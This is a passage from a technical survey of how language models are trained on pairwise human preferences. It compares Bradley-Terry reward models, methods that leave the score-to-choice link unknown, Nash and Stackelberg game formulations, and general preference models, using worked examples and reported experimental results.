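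The recorded votes must also contain a winner. If annotators are evenly split on every pair and a different annotator judges each pair, the chance that some answer wins all its comparisons is K/2^(K−1) for K answers. That is 50% for four answers and 3.5% for nine. Xiao and colleagues note that even with three annotators, a cycle among some of the answers becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls reward-based training statistically fragile on similar grounds. A cycle among weak answers does no harm if a strong answer beats them all, but close contests among the best answers can leave no winner.

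OpenAI has one annotator rank four to nine answers, which avoids this problem because one person's ranking has no cycles. But the winner is then that person's favourite. In the running example, A would come first 60% of the time and B 40%, as if developers let a randomly chosen voter decide.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of hiring more annotators. Their remedy is to take a majority vote on each pair, which they concede needs far more labels. When the population splits 60–40 on a question, the result of a three-person vote matches the population's majority 65% of the time, and that of an eleven-person vote 75%.

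In policy training, β must also be small enough for the top-scoring answer to become the most likely one, even if the starting model rarely produces it. If the starting model produces A 99 times as often as the higher-scoring B, B becomes more likely than A only when β is below about 0.07.

### What a score recovers from the data

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that a true score exists. Their first result describes a way of building data that fits a Bradley-Terry model exactly. For each prompt, draw the chosen answer from one source, p₊, and the rejected answer from another, p₋, independently of each other. The pair then appears with y chosen and y' rejected in proportion to p₊(y)·p₋(y'), and the other way round in proportion to p₊(y')·p₋(y). Dividing the first by the second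 gives the odds that y is the chosen answer:

[p₊(y)/p₋(y)] / [p₊(y')/p₋(y')].

These are Bradley-Terry odds with the score r(x,y) = log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)). If the good source writes one answer 6% of the time and the bad source writes it 2% of the time, its score is log 3, or 1.1. If the good source writes another answer 1% of the time and the bad source writes it 4% of the time, that answer's score is −1.4. The first answer is the chosen one in 92% of the pairs containing both.

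A Bradley-Terry model can fit its data exactly without capturing anything that people value. Developers can produce such a fit by having a strong model write the chosen answers and a weak model write the rejected ones. The score then measures only how much more typical an answer is of the strong model than of the weak one. If the strong model happens to use more bullet points, bullet points will raise the score.

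Other ways of building data do not fit this pattern. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of making the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. The two answers are then far from independent, which suggests that a Bradley-Terry model may be misspecified for such data.

A closest-fit theorem covers the case where no single set of scores reproduces the true preferences. For each pair of answers, KL divergence measures the gap between the true preference distribution and the one the scores imply. The average loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, and which model is closest depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

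This creates a problem for the advice of Sun and colleagues, who recommend comparing answers of fairly similar quality because lopsided comparisons give little information about the size of a gap. The same small error in a preference probability produces an error in the gap about 25 times as large at 99% as at 50%. In the running example, the lopsided pair is B and C, on which everyone agrees. Suppose developers compare B and C only a tenth as often as each of the other two pairs.

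| Comparison | Annotators | Fit with equal comparisons | Fit with few B–C comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% | 56% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% | 64% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% | 59% |

Now A ranks first instead of B, and most of the error falls on the neglected pair, B and C. The order switches once that pair gets less than a third as many comparisons as each of the other pairs. If a true score exists, the choice of pairs affects only how quickly training finds it, but otherwise the choice helps determine which answer ranks first.

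Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with 16 items. They built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, one that fitted the model exactly and one that didn't. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model fitted. When it didn't, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points, and part of the remaining error came from misspecification.

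### How many comparisons a score needs

Pukdee and colleagues show that, if a true score exists, two properties determine how much data training needs to learn the order of answers. One is the margin, the gap between two answers' true scores. An estimate gets the order right whenever its error is smaller than the margin, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is wide. This is consistent with the warning about lopsided comparisons, because the size of a wide margin is hard to measure even though the order is easy to learn.

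The other property is connectivity, which describes how well the compared pairs connect the answers that developers care about. Suppose annotators compare medical answers with each other and legal answers with each other, but never a medical answer with a legal one. If each answer has its own score, raising or lowering all the medical scores by the same amount fits the data equally well, so connectivity is zero. In general, connectivity is low when two scoring functions can agree on nearly all the compared pairs but differ widely on the answers developers care about.

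To see whether this helps with real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, using labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
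| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety-focused datasets do worst. They have wide margins but low connectivity to general instructions. SHP comes second, with the narrowest margins and the highest connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly beats HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test was drawn from the same collection.

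*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), by Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, gives the clearest account of what a score saves, using a small example. A prompt has K answers, and n annotators vote on each of the M = K(K−1)/2 pairs. One method estimates each preference probability separately, from the n votes on that pair. The other gives each answer a score based on its average vote share against all the other answers, and estimates each preference probability as one half plus the difference between the two answers' scores. The example assumes that the true probabilities also have this form, which is linear in the score difference rather than logistic.

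With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error on any pair is no more than

√(log(2M/δ) / (2n)) for the separate estimates, and

√(2(K−1)·log(2K/δ) / (nK²)) for the scores.

With 50 answers, 20 votes per pair and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.52 for the separate estimates and 0.12 for the scores. Both methods use the same 24,500 votes, but each separate estimate uses only 20 of them, while each score pools the 980 that involve its answer.

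These are upper bounds, and actual errors are usually smaller. The first bound is useless, since guessing 50% for every pair could never be wrong by more than 50 percentage points. Typical errors are still clearly smaller with scores. For evenly matched answers, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for a separate estimate and about 2 for an estimate based on scores.

Larger errors matter more in policy training than in an opinion poll. As Formenti and colleagues explain, training a policy favours answers that the preference model overrates, so the errors don't average out. Suppose all 50 answers are equally good and a developer looks for the one that does best against a particular rival. With separate estimates, the apparent best will seem to win about 75% of the time because of lucky votes. With pooled scores, it will seem to win about 54% of the time. Both figures should be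 50%, so a policy trained on the separate estimates would be optimised for a much larger false gain.

The comparison favors scores in two ways. First, practical general preference models also share information between pairs, because a network computes their predictions from the text. The models that Formenti and colleagues train, for instance, reduce each answer to 16 numbers and predict every preference from those numbers. Second, the comparison assumes that a true score exists. None does in the running example, and the pooled method is wrong by about 17 percentage points on every pair, however many people vote. A separate estimate of the 60–40 split between A and B has a larger typical error than that with one vote, but a smaller one with about nine or more. Most preference data have one vote per pair, so a score can be more accurate even when it is misspecified.

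## The view that the link between scores and choices should be estimated

Pooling votes across pairs requires a score for each answer, but not the logistic curve. Economists began estimating choice models without fixing the curve in the 1970s, and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies their methods to language models. It keeps one score per answer and estimates from the data how a gap between scores turns into a share of votes.

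### A ladder of weaker assumptions

The Bradley-Terry model fixes the link between scores and choices in advance. A less restrictive model still gives each answer a score s and assumes P(y≻y'|x) = F(s(y) − s(y')), but the increasing curve F is unknown.

The next step is to drop both the scores and the formula and keep only an order. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, study a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, the items can be ordered so that if i ranks above j, then i is at least as likely as j to be chosen over any other item. Any model with a score and an increasing link meets this condition, because an item with a higher score has a larger score difference over every rival.

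Choices can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity even when no scores fit them under any link, as an example with four cars shows. Buyers always choose the more economical car if it goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre, and otherwise they choose by comfort, with some randomness. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 of 8 comparisons, car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8, car 1 beats car 3 in 7 of 8, and car 2 beats car 4 every time. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If scores fit these choices, s₁ − s₂ would be greater than s₃ − s₄, because car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4. Rearranging gives s₁ − s₃ > s₂ − s₄, so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but it wins only 7 of 8 comparisons while car 2 wins all of them.

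Dropping the formula requires surprisingly little extra data. Shah and colleagues prove that with n items and one comparison of each pair, the average squared error in the estimated probabilities can shrink in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is nearly the rate for a known link. But their estimator has to search every possible order of the items, and 20 items have more than two quintillion orders. A fast method based on matrix algebra also converges, but its error is only guaranteed to shrink at a rate of about 1/√n.

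Weaker forms of transitivity save almost no data. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i usually beats k. Moderate stochastic transitivity also requires i's win rate over k to be at least the lower of the other two win rates. Under either condition, the worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumption.

The least restrictive model gives every pair of items its own probability, so cycles are possible. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) proposes a slightly more restrictive model, which still allows cycles but assumes that a few hidden numbers per item account for most of the table of probabilities.

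### What a wrong link changes

Suppose a true score s exists with some increasing link F*, and developers fit the logistic model anyway. If scores are unrestricted and developers draw pairs independently from a pool, the Borda theorem says that the fit ranks answers by

Borda(y) = Σ_z q(z)·F*(s(y) − s(z)).

Raising s(y) raises every term that involves another answer, so the Borda order is the true order. The logistic fit therefore ranks the answers correctly whatever the true link is. A similar argument works for a fitted probit and needs only strong stochastic transitivity, so the four cars would also come out in the right order.

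The gaps are another matter. For his experiments, Kallus uses the link

F*(t) = ½σ(4(t − 1.5)) + ½σ(4(t + 1.5)).

If every annotator leaned 1.5 points towards one of the two answers, chosen by coin toss, a 1-point gap between the answers' scores would give the better answer 56% of the votes, and a 2-point gap would give it 94%. A logistic model would convert these shares to gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so the second gap would appear more than eleven times as large as the first, when it is really twice as large.

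This uneven stretching carries over to the trained policy, and no single β can undo it. Suppose two prompts each have two equally likely answers, with a true gap of 1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. With β at 1, the ideal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time on the first prompt and 88% on the second. Training on the logistic scores gives 56% and 94% instead. Raising β to 1.38 brings the second prompt back to 88% but lowers the first to 54%.

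The logistic fit is sure to keep the correct order only if annotators compare every pair equally often. Suppose K is 1 point above L, L is 1 point above M, and N is 1.8 points above M, so K is 0.2 points better than N. If annotators compare only those three pairs, the logistic fit puts K 0.48 above M and N 2.03 above M. It therefore ranks N first, however many annotators take part.

Restricting the set of scoring functions can reverse the order too. In a hypothetical case, a reward model gives fixed numbers of points for each worked example and each source cited, and the true values are 1 for an example and 0.9 for a source. On nearly all prompts, the two answers differ by either one example or two sources. Annotators prefer the extra example 56% of the time and the two extra sources 88% of the time. The logistic fit assigns 0.24 to an example and 1.02 to a source, so the model ranks an answer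 with one more source above an answer with one more example. If developers add a few direct comparisons of the two, an unrestricted model could rank those answers correctly, but this one would still get them wrong.

### Fitting a policy with an unknown link

Kallus starts, as DPO does, from the formula for the ideal policy. For each answer, define h(x,y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If π is the ideal policy, then

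P(y≻y'|x) = Ψ(h(x,y) − h(x,y')),

where Ψ is an increasing curve. DPO assumes that Ψ is logistic, and Kallus leaves it free. Statisticians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two answers affect the choice only through one number, the index h(x,y) − h(x,y'). The weight β drops out because the unknown curve absorbs it.

Score gaps can be measured without knowing the link in advance. Gaps add up, which limits how far one can stretch the scale and adjust the link to match. If K beats L 60% of the time and L beats M 60% of the time, the two gaps are equal under any strictly increasing link. The gap between K and M is then twice as large, and K's win rate against M gives the link's value at that doubled gap. With enough overlapping comparisons, covering gaps of all sizes, the data determine the scores up to one overall scale and a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't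 affect the policy. Developers set the scale by deciding how far the policy may move from the starting model, measured by KL divergence.

The comparisons of examples and sources above don't overlap in this way. They show that two sources are worth more than one example, but no one could tell from them whether one source is worth more than one example without already knowing the link.

Kallus proposes three ways to fit the policy:

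- Profiled SPO sorts the recorded pairs by a candidate policy's index, fits the best increasing staircase through the results, and judges the policy by how well that staircase predicts the votes. It then adjusts the policy and repeats.
- Orthogonalized SPO estimates the curve by averaging the votes on pairs with a similar index. Its design makes the policy less sensitive to mistakes in the curve, because their effect is roughly proportional to the square of their size.
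- Ranking SPO never estimates the curve. It looks for a policy whose index is higher on the pairs where the second answer won than on the pairs where it lost, a test on which the true index does best under any increasing link. The practical version resembles DPO, but applies the logistic loss to the summed margins of two comparisons.

The main guarantee is that the learned policy approaches the ideal one as data accumulate, whatever the link. For profiled SPO, Kallus proves that this happens but not how fast. For orthogonalized SPO and ranking SPO, the error shrinks at roughly 1/√n when the set of policies is simple. For one richer set, the guaranteed rates are n^(−1/4) for orthogonalized SPO and n^(−1/12) for ranking SPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for orthogonalized SPO and about 4,000 times as much for ranking SPO. These results all assume that a true score exists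 and that the policy network can represent the ideal policy.

Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices among ten actions, with 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs. All of them did well when the link was logistic. As the link moved away from that shape, DPO got steadily worse, and so did ranking SPO, whose practical version still uses a logistic loss. Profiled SPO barely changed, but its performance started lower. Orthogonalized SPO did best throughout.

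A second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with two answers to each of 5,000 prompts and an existing reward model's score as the true score. DPO again did worse as the link became less logistic. The new methods were less affected, and ranking SPO was the most stable of them this time. Kallus ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively. Both tests assumed a single true score, so they can show the effect of a wrong link but not how often the link is wrong for human annotators.

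### Using only the direction of a preference

Under any increasing link, an output that judges prefer more than half the time has the higher score. The algorithm in *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) relies only on this fact. It shifts all of a policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, has the old and new versions each produce outputs, and asks judges which they prefer. If the majority favours the new version, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction, and otherwise it moves them the opposite way. Each step is imprecise, but on average the steps raise the policy's score.

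Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a point where no small change would raise its average reward much. How close it gets depends partly on how well judges can tell two policies apart. In their bound, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In their main experiments, they trained networks with about 6,000 parameters to control simulated robots, whereas even a small language model like Qwen3-0.6B has about 600 million.

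In those experiments, the judges' choices followed either a logistic or a linear link, but the other methods in the table always assumed a logistic one. ZPG, an earlier algorithm by Zhang and Ying, uses the assumed link to estimate the size of each difference as well as its direction.

| Final average reward | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
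| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When the link changed, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points in each task, while ZPG lost about 390 in one and 250 in the other. The standard method did badly under both links, so a wrong link can't have been its main problem. The setting was also favorable, with 101 simulated judges voting on every pair.

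The direction of a vote can itself be misleading. Zhang and Ying give an example in which judges always pick the output with the higher reward. One policy always earns 1. Suppose the other earns 2 a quarter of the time, and otherwise has a 20% chance of earning 5 and an 80% chance of earning nothing. The second policy earns more on average, 1.25, but wins only 40% of comparisons, so the algorithm would move away from it.

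With a linear link this conflict disappears, because the average win rate then depends only on the average reward. The "wrong" link in the experiments was therefore an easy one for Sign-SZPO. Asking judges to compare large batches of outputs also reduces the problem in theory, but an annotator would find it hard to compare the average quality of two batches.

### Near-certain preferences

A model with scores predicts contests nobody has judged by adding up gaps. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that these predictions become fragile when some preferences are nearly unanimous. Suppose K beats M 99% of the time and M beats L 2% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that K beats L 67% of the time. If training puts the first figure at 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%, and if training puts it at 99.99%,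 the prediction rises to 99.5%. (The paper gives this last figure as 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

The fragility arises because the curve is flat near certainty, where a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in the gap between scores. Xu and Kankanhalli extend the result to any smooth link that levels off towards 0 and 1. Estimating the link therefore doesn't remove the fragility. It also adds a difficulty, because the data constrain the curve's shape least at these flat ends.

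They looked for the effect by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In one set of runs, dogs beat cats in 99% of the comparisons, cats beat birds in anywhere from 0 to 100%, and no comparison set dogs against birds. Fairly small changes in the data could swing the model's preference for dogs over birds from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. Some swings fell outside the range the theory predicts, perhaps because the model already had preferences about animals.

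Developers can soften near-unanimous preferences to make the other predictions steadier, but the model then understates how strongly people agree. Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that rankings of three or more answers are less prone to the problem than pairs, though they cost more to collect.

### Adding a second preference model

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the simple reward model and try to fit it with less noise. They first train an auxiliary preference model, which can be more flexible and need not use scores. They then fit the main model with a loss in three parts:

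loss on the recorded choices
− loss the auxiliary model expects on those same pairs
+ loss the auxiliary model expects on fresh pairs drawn from π_ref.

If the recorded answers also came from π_ref, the last two parts cancel on average, so the main model is still fitted to the same target. But developers can generate as many fresh pairs as they like, which removes much of the random variation from which pairs annotators happened to see. This variation matters only when the main model is misspecified, because otherwise the choice of pairs doesn't bias the scores. In theory, the method therefore has no advantage in large samples when the main model is correctly specified.

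On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a GPT model picked the new method's answers over DPO's in 78–81% of cases, and over those of the strongest of the nine alternatives in 53–64%. The gains were smaller on a summarisation task where the researchers didn't have the model that wrote the recorded answers.

Randomly flipped labels don't rule out a single score. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the preference probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8·σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' scores, and this probability still rises with the gap. Ye and colleagues treat the Anthropic data as a case where the Bradley-Terry model fails, because earlier work got its best results on that data by assuming such flips. But the flips only make the link wrong, so the methods of Kallus could handle them.

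The method reduces noise but doesn't improve the target, because with unlimited data it reaches the same scores as ordinary training. In the running example, if the starting model gives the three answers equally often, the method still scores B 0.31 above A.

### Where every link fails

No link can fit the running example, because the example violates strong stochastic transitivity. Since 60% of annotators prefer A to B, A has to score higher than B. A should then beat C at least as often as B does, but A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 100% of the time.

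A free link improves the fit. With equal numbers of comparisons and unlimited data, the best fit under any increasing curve ranks B first, A second and C third. It gets A against C and B against C exactly right but predicts an even split between A and B, which is wrong by 10 points. The logistic model gets all three probabilities wrong by 18 points. But the free link still ranks B above A, although 60% of annotators prefer A. Any lead for B smaller than A's lead over C fits equally well, so the trained policy could favour B slightly or strongly.

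Sign-SZPO would end up with A. It compares each new policy with the current one, so it favors answers that more often beat the current policy's output. While the policy gives C more than a fifth of the time, B does better than A. C always does worst, so its share keeps falling, and once it drops below a fifth, A does better than B and the policy eventually settles on A. So two methods designed to work under any link give different answers for the same population, because there is no true score for them to find.

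The example satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, since A beats C exactly as often as A beats B. A model loose enough to represent these annotators correctly therefore makes such weak assumptions about order that, according to the results of Shah and colleagues, they save almost no data.

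## The view that the score should be replaced by pairwise preferences

Since no scores fit the running example under any link function, some researchers train a general preference model instead of assigning scores. It predicts P(y≻y'|x) from both answers together. But such a model doesn't give answer A a score of its own, so developers have nothing to maximise.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score with a game in which two policies compete to produce the answer that annotators prefer. Developers train towards a policy that no opponent can beat.

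### A game between two policies

The preference model can start as a language model prompted to output which of two answers is better. Developers then fine-tune it on human choices with the loss −log P(chosen≻rejected). This loss has the same form as the usual reward-model loss, but the probability no longer has to be computed from the difference between two scores.

For two policies π and π', define

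P(π≻π'|x) = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y|x)·π'(y'|x)·P(y≻y'|x).

This is the chance that a random annotator prefers π's answer. The first player wants it high and the second wants it low, so the first player's problem is

max over π, min over π', of P(π≻π').

A solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Either player can draw by copying the other's policy, so the value of the game is one half. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half the time against any other policy. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also attributes this guarantee to the method.

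In the running example, the equilibrium policy gives A every time. B and C each win only 40% of comparisons with A, so every other policy loses to this one. The policy never gives B, even though B has the highest Bradley-Terry score when annotators compare all pairs equally often. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives it, for the same reason.

### Training towards the equilibrium

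As in RLHF, developers usually want the policy to stay near its starting point. Munos and colleagues charge each player for its own drift, so the first player's payoff becomes

P(π≻π') − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π'‖π_ref).

With any β above zero, this game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y≻π*)/β).

The formula matches the ideal RLHF policy, except that the score is the answer's win rate against the policy itself. That win rate is a Borda score with the policy's answers as the pool. This pool changes as the policy learns, whereas in ordinary reward-model training it stays fixed once developers have collected the comparisons.

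The algorithm, Nash-MD (for "mirror descent"), repeats two steps. It first blends the current policy with the starting model:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ)·π_ref(y)^(ηβ).

It then raises the probability of answers that do well against the blend:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y)·exp(η·P(y≻π_mix)).

The step size η shrinks over time as 2/(β(t+2)), starting from t = 0. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the three answers equally often, the policy changes as follows.

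| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| 2 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| 3 | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| Equilibrium | 64% | 31% | 5% |

B leads at first, but A, the majority's favourite, overtakes it once C is rare, as it does under Sign-SZPO. With a penalty strength β of 0.01, the equilibrium gives A more than 99.9% of the time, but when β is above about 0.43, the penalty keeps C common enough for B to stay ahead.

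Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). With β at 0.1, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds, and making β ten times smaller multiplies the number of rounds needed by a hundred. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities. For a language model, the practical version samples one answer from the policy and one from a blend, and uses the predicted preference between them as the reward. Nash-MD doesn't need a store of past policies to play against, as older methods for solving games often do, and which would take a lot of memory with language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, names the two-sided optimisation as the method's drawback, since RLHF optimises only one side.

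### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had studied the same solution, called a "maximal lottery", for decades. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. A lottery here is a random choice among the options. The margin of option y over option y' is the number of voters who prefer y minus the number who prefer y'. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or more.

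Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning without a KL penalty produces a maximal lottery. The margin divided by the number of voters is 2P(y≻y') − 1, so the average margin is at least zero exactly when the win rate is at least one half. The result also holds when some annotators like two answers equally, provided they choose between them at random.

A cycle shows why the solution sometimes has to be random. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives C, and any other fixed answer has the same weakness. Against an even mixture, however, every answer wins

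(1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2

of the time, so no policy can beat the mixture.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained the language model Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 simulated choices between colours from such a population. Standard RLHF produced a model that always named the same colour, in this run green. A game-based method called SPO produced one that named each colour about a third of the time. They also tried both methods on their five-person example, in which blue is the majority's favourite. The RLHF model settled on red and the SPO model on blue. When they removed green, both settled on blue. The experiments used one-word answers and invented voters, so they confirm that the algorithms behave as the theory predicts but don't show how much this matters for real requests.

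The third option made no difference to SPO, and this is one of the main attractions of maximal lotteries. In the running example, refusals in the comparison pool can switch a reward model's preference from A to B, but they can't change the maximal lottery, because A beats B in a majority vote no matter how many refusals developers sample. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only random voting rule to satisfy a version of Arrow's conditions.

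### Representing cycles with a few numbers per answer

A model that takes two answers at once needs 1,225 runs of the network to compare every pair among 50 answers, while a reward model needs 50 runs to score them. Its prediction can also depend on which answer comes first in the input.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, solve both problems with their General Preference Model. The network processes each answer once and turns it into a short list of numbers, its embedding. With two numbers per answer, (a, b) for y and (a', b') for y', the score of the pair is

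s(y≻y') = a·b' − b·a',

and the preference probability is σ(s). Swapping the answers flips the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities always add up to one. With more than two numbers, the model applies this formula to each successive pair of numbers and adds up the results, with weights that depend on the prompt. The embeddings for 50 answers take 50 runs, and the comparisons after that are simple arithmetic.

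If b is always 1, the score reduces to a − a', which is the Bradley-Terry model. Letting b vary makes cycles possible. For example, if three answers are at (0.9, 0), (−0.45, 0.78) and (−0.45, −0.78), evenly spaced around a circle, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 67% of the time. Two numbers per answer also come close to reproducing the running example. With A at (1, 0), B at (5.7, 0.4) and C at (−5.7, 0.4), the model gives A a 60% chance of beating each of the others and B a 99% chance of beating C. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers per answer, the formula can reproduce any table of pair scores.

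Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback's ratings, for example with honesty beating truthfulness, truthfulness beating helpfulness, and helpfulness beating honesty. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of choices correctly on all four. A Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63% correctly, which they compare to random guessing. No score could have exceeded 67%, because any ranking of three answers in a cycle gets at least one of the three pairs wrong.

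Results on ordinary preferences are closer. RewardBench tests how often a model picks the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning tasks. With the small Gemma-2B as the base, the average rose from 74.9% with Bradley-Terry to 82.3% with the best embedding size. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 90.6% to 91.9%, and Bradley-Terry stayed slightly ahead on reasoning at every embedding size. The gains may not come from representing cyclic preferences, since a model with more numbers per answer is more flexible in other ways too.

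Skew-symmetry also helps when there is no Condorcet winner. The policy can still be required to stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that Nash learning meets this requirement if the two predictions for each pair add up to one. The General Preference Model guarantees this sum, but several preference models in use, including the one Munos and colleagues used, don't.

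### Do the trained policies do better?

The first experiments, on summarising Reddit posts, are now mainly of historical interest. Munos and colleagues trained twelve Nash variants and had the language model PaLM 2 Large compare their summaries with those of an RLHF model. Only five variants beat RLHF. PaLM 2 Large preferred the best one's summaries 59.8% of the time, a figure that surveys still repeat. Munos and colleagues warned that the comparison wasn't fair, because the quality of the underlying preference and reward models also affects the outcome.

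In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with two game-based methods, using either a Bradley-Terry model or a General Preference Model for feedback. They ran each method for three rounds with feedback models of two sizes, which gives twelve comparisons. GPT-4-turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. Training with the General Preference Model produced the higher win rate in all twelve, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points.

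But the General Preference Model also produced longer answers, and AI judges tend to favour length. In one case its answers averaged 3,249 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,969 for the Bradley-Terry model. AlpacaEval reports a second win rate that corrects for length, and on that measure Bradley-Terry did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. Better predictions on RewardBench therefore did not clearly lead to better policies.

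*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) compared training methods using five simulated annotators, each of whom cared about one quality, such as correctness or brevity. It defined the preference probability as the share of annotators who favoured an answer. When used to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, Nash-MD beat a standard RLHF method in 61% of comparisons. The same preference function that guided the Nash training also judged these comparisons, so the result shows that Nash-MD is good at optimising its own target but is weaker evidence of what people would prefer.

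Errors in the preference model may matter as much as the choice of game. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) trains a version of the equilibrium policy that allows for such errors and compares it with Nash-MD on 1,000 summarisation prompts, using two small base models. At the larger of two robustness settings, three outside AI judges preferred the robust version in 57–72% of comparisons. At the smaller setting, the results ranged from 46% to 76%, and most were close to even.

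### Letting one player answer second

In Nash learning, both policies answer at the same time. Pásztor and colleagues instead have one policy, the Leader, answer first. A second policy, the Follower, sees that answer and tries to improve on it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The Leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. Without a KL penalty, the game always has a solution in which neither policy randomises.

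In the three-way cycle, the Follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A. This helps a user who keeps asking for another answer. A user whose favourite is A has a 56% chance of seeing it within two draws from the even mixture and a 70% chance within three. With the Follower, the chances rise to 67% and 100%, because three answers cover the whole cycle.

In the experiment with simulated annotators, the Leader's answers tied with Nash-MD's, and the Follower's beat Nash-MD's 59% of the time. The Follower had a first draft to work from, but a draft alone was not enough to produce better answers. When Pásztor and colleagues prompted the Nash-MD model to improve its own answers, judges had no preference between the old and new versions.

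They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 recipe and compared it with the version its developers had trained with DPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate, length-corrected | AlpacaEval win rate, raw | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| Stackelberg, Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

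The Follower wins clearly with the length correction and loses without it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the correction instead favoured the Bradley-Terry model. The DPO version also learned from different answers and judges, so the table can't isolate the effect of the game.

The running example shows a limit of the second answer. A beats both alternatives, so the Follower's best reply to A is A again. A user from the 40% who object to the verdict could keep asking for another answer and get a verdict every time.

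*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps pairwise preferences but replaces the game with a Markov chain. Formenti and colleagues use a Leader and a Follower to find comparisons that a preference model probably gets wrong, so that people can label them.

### Giving the majority's favourite every time

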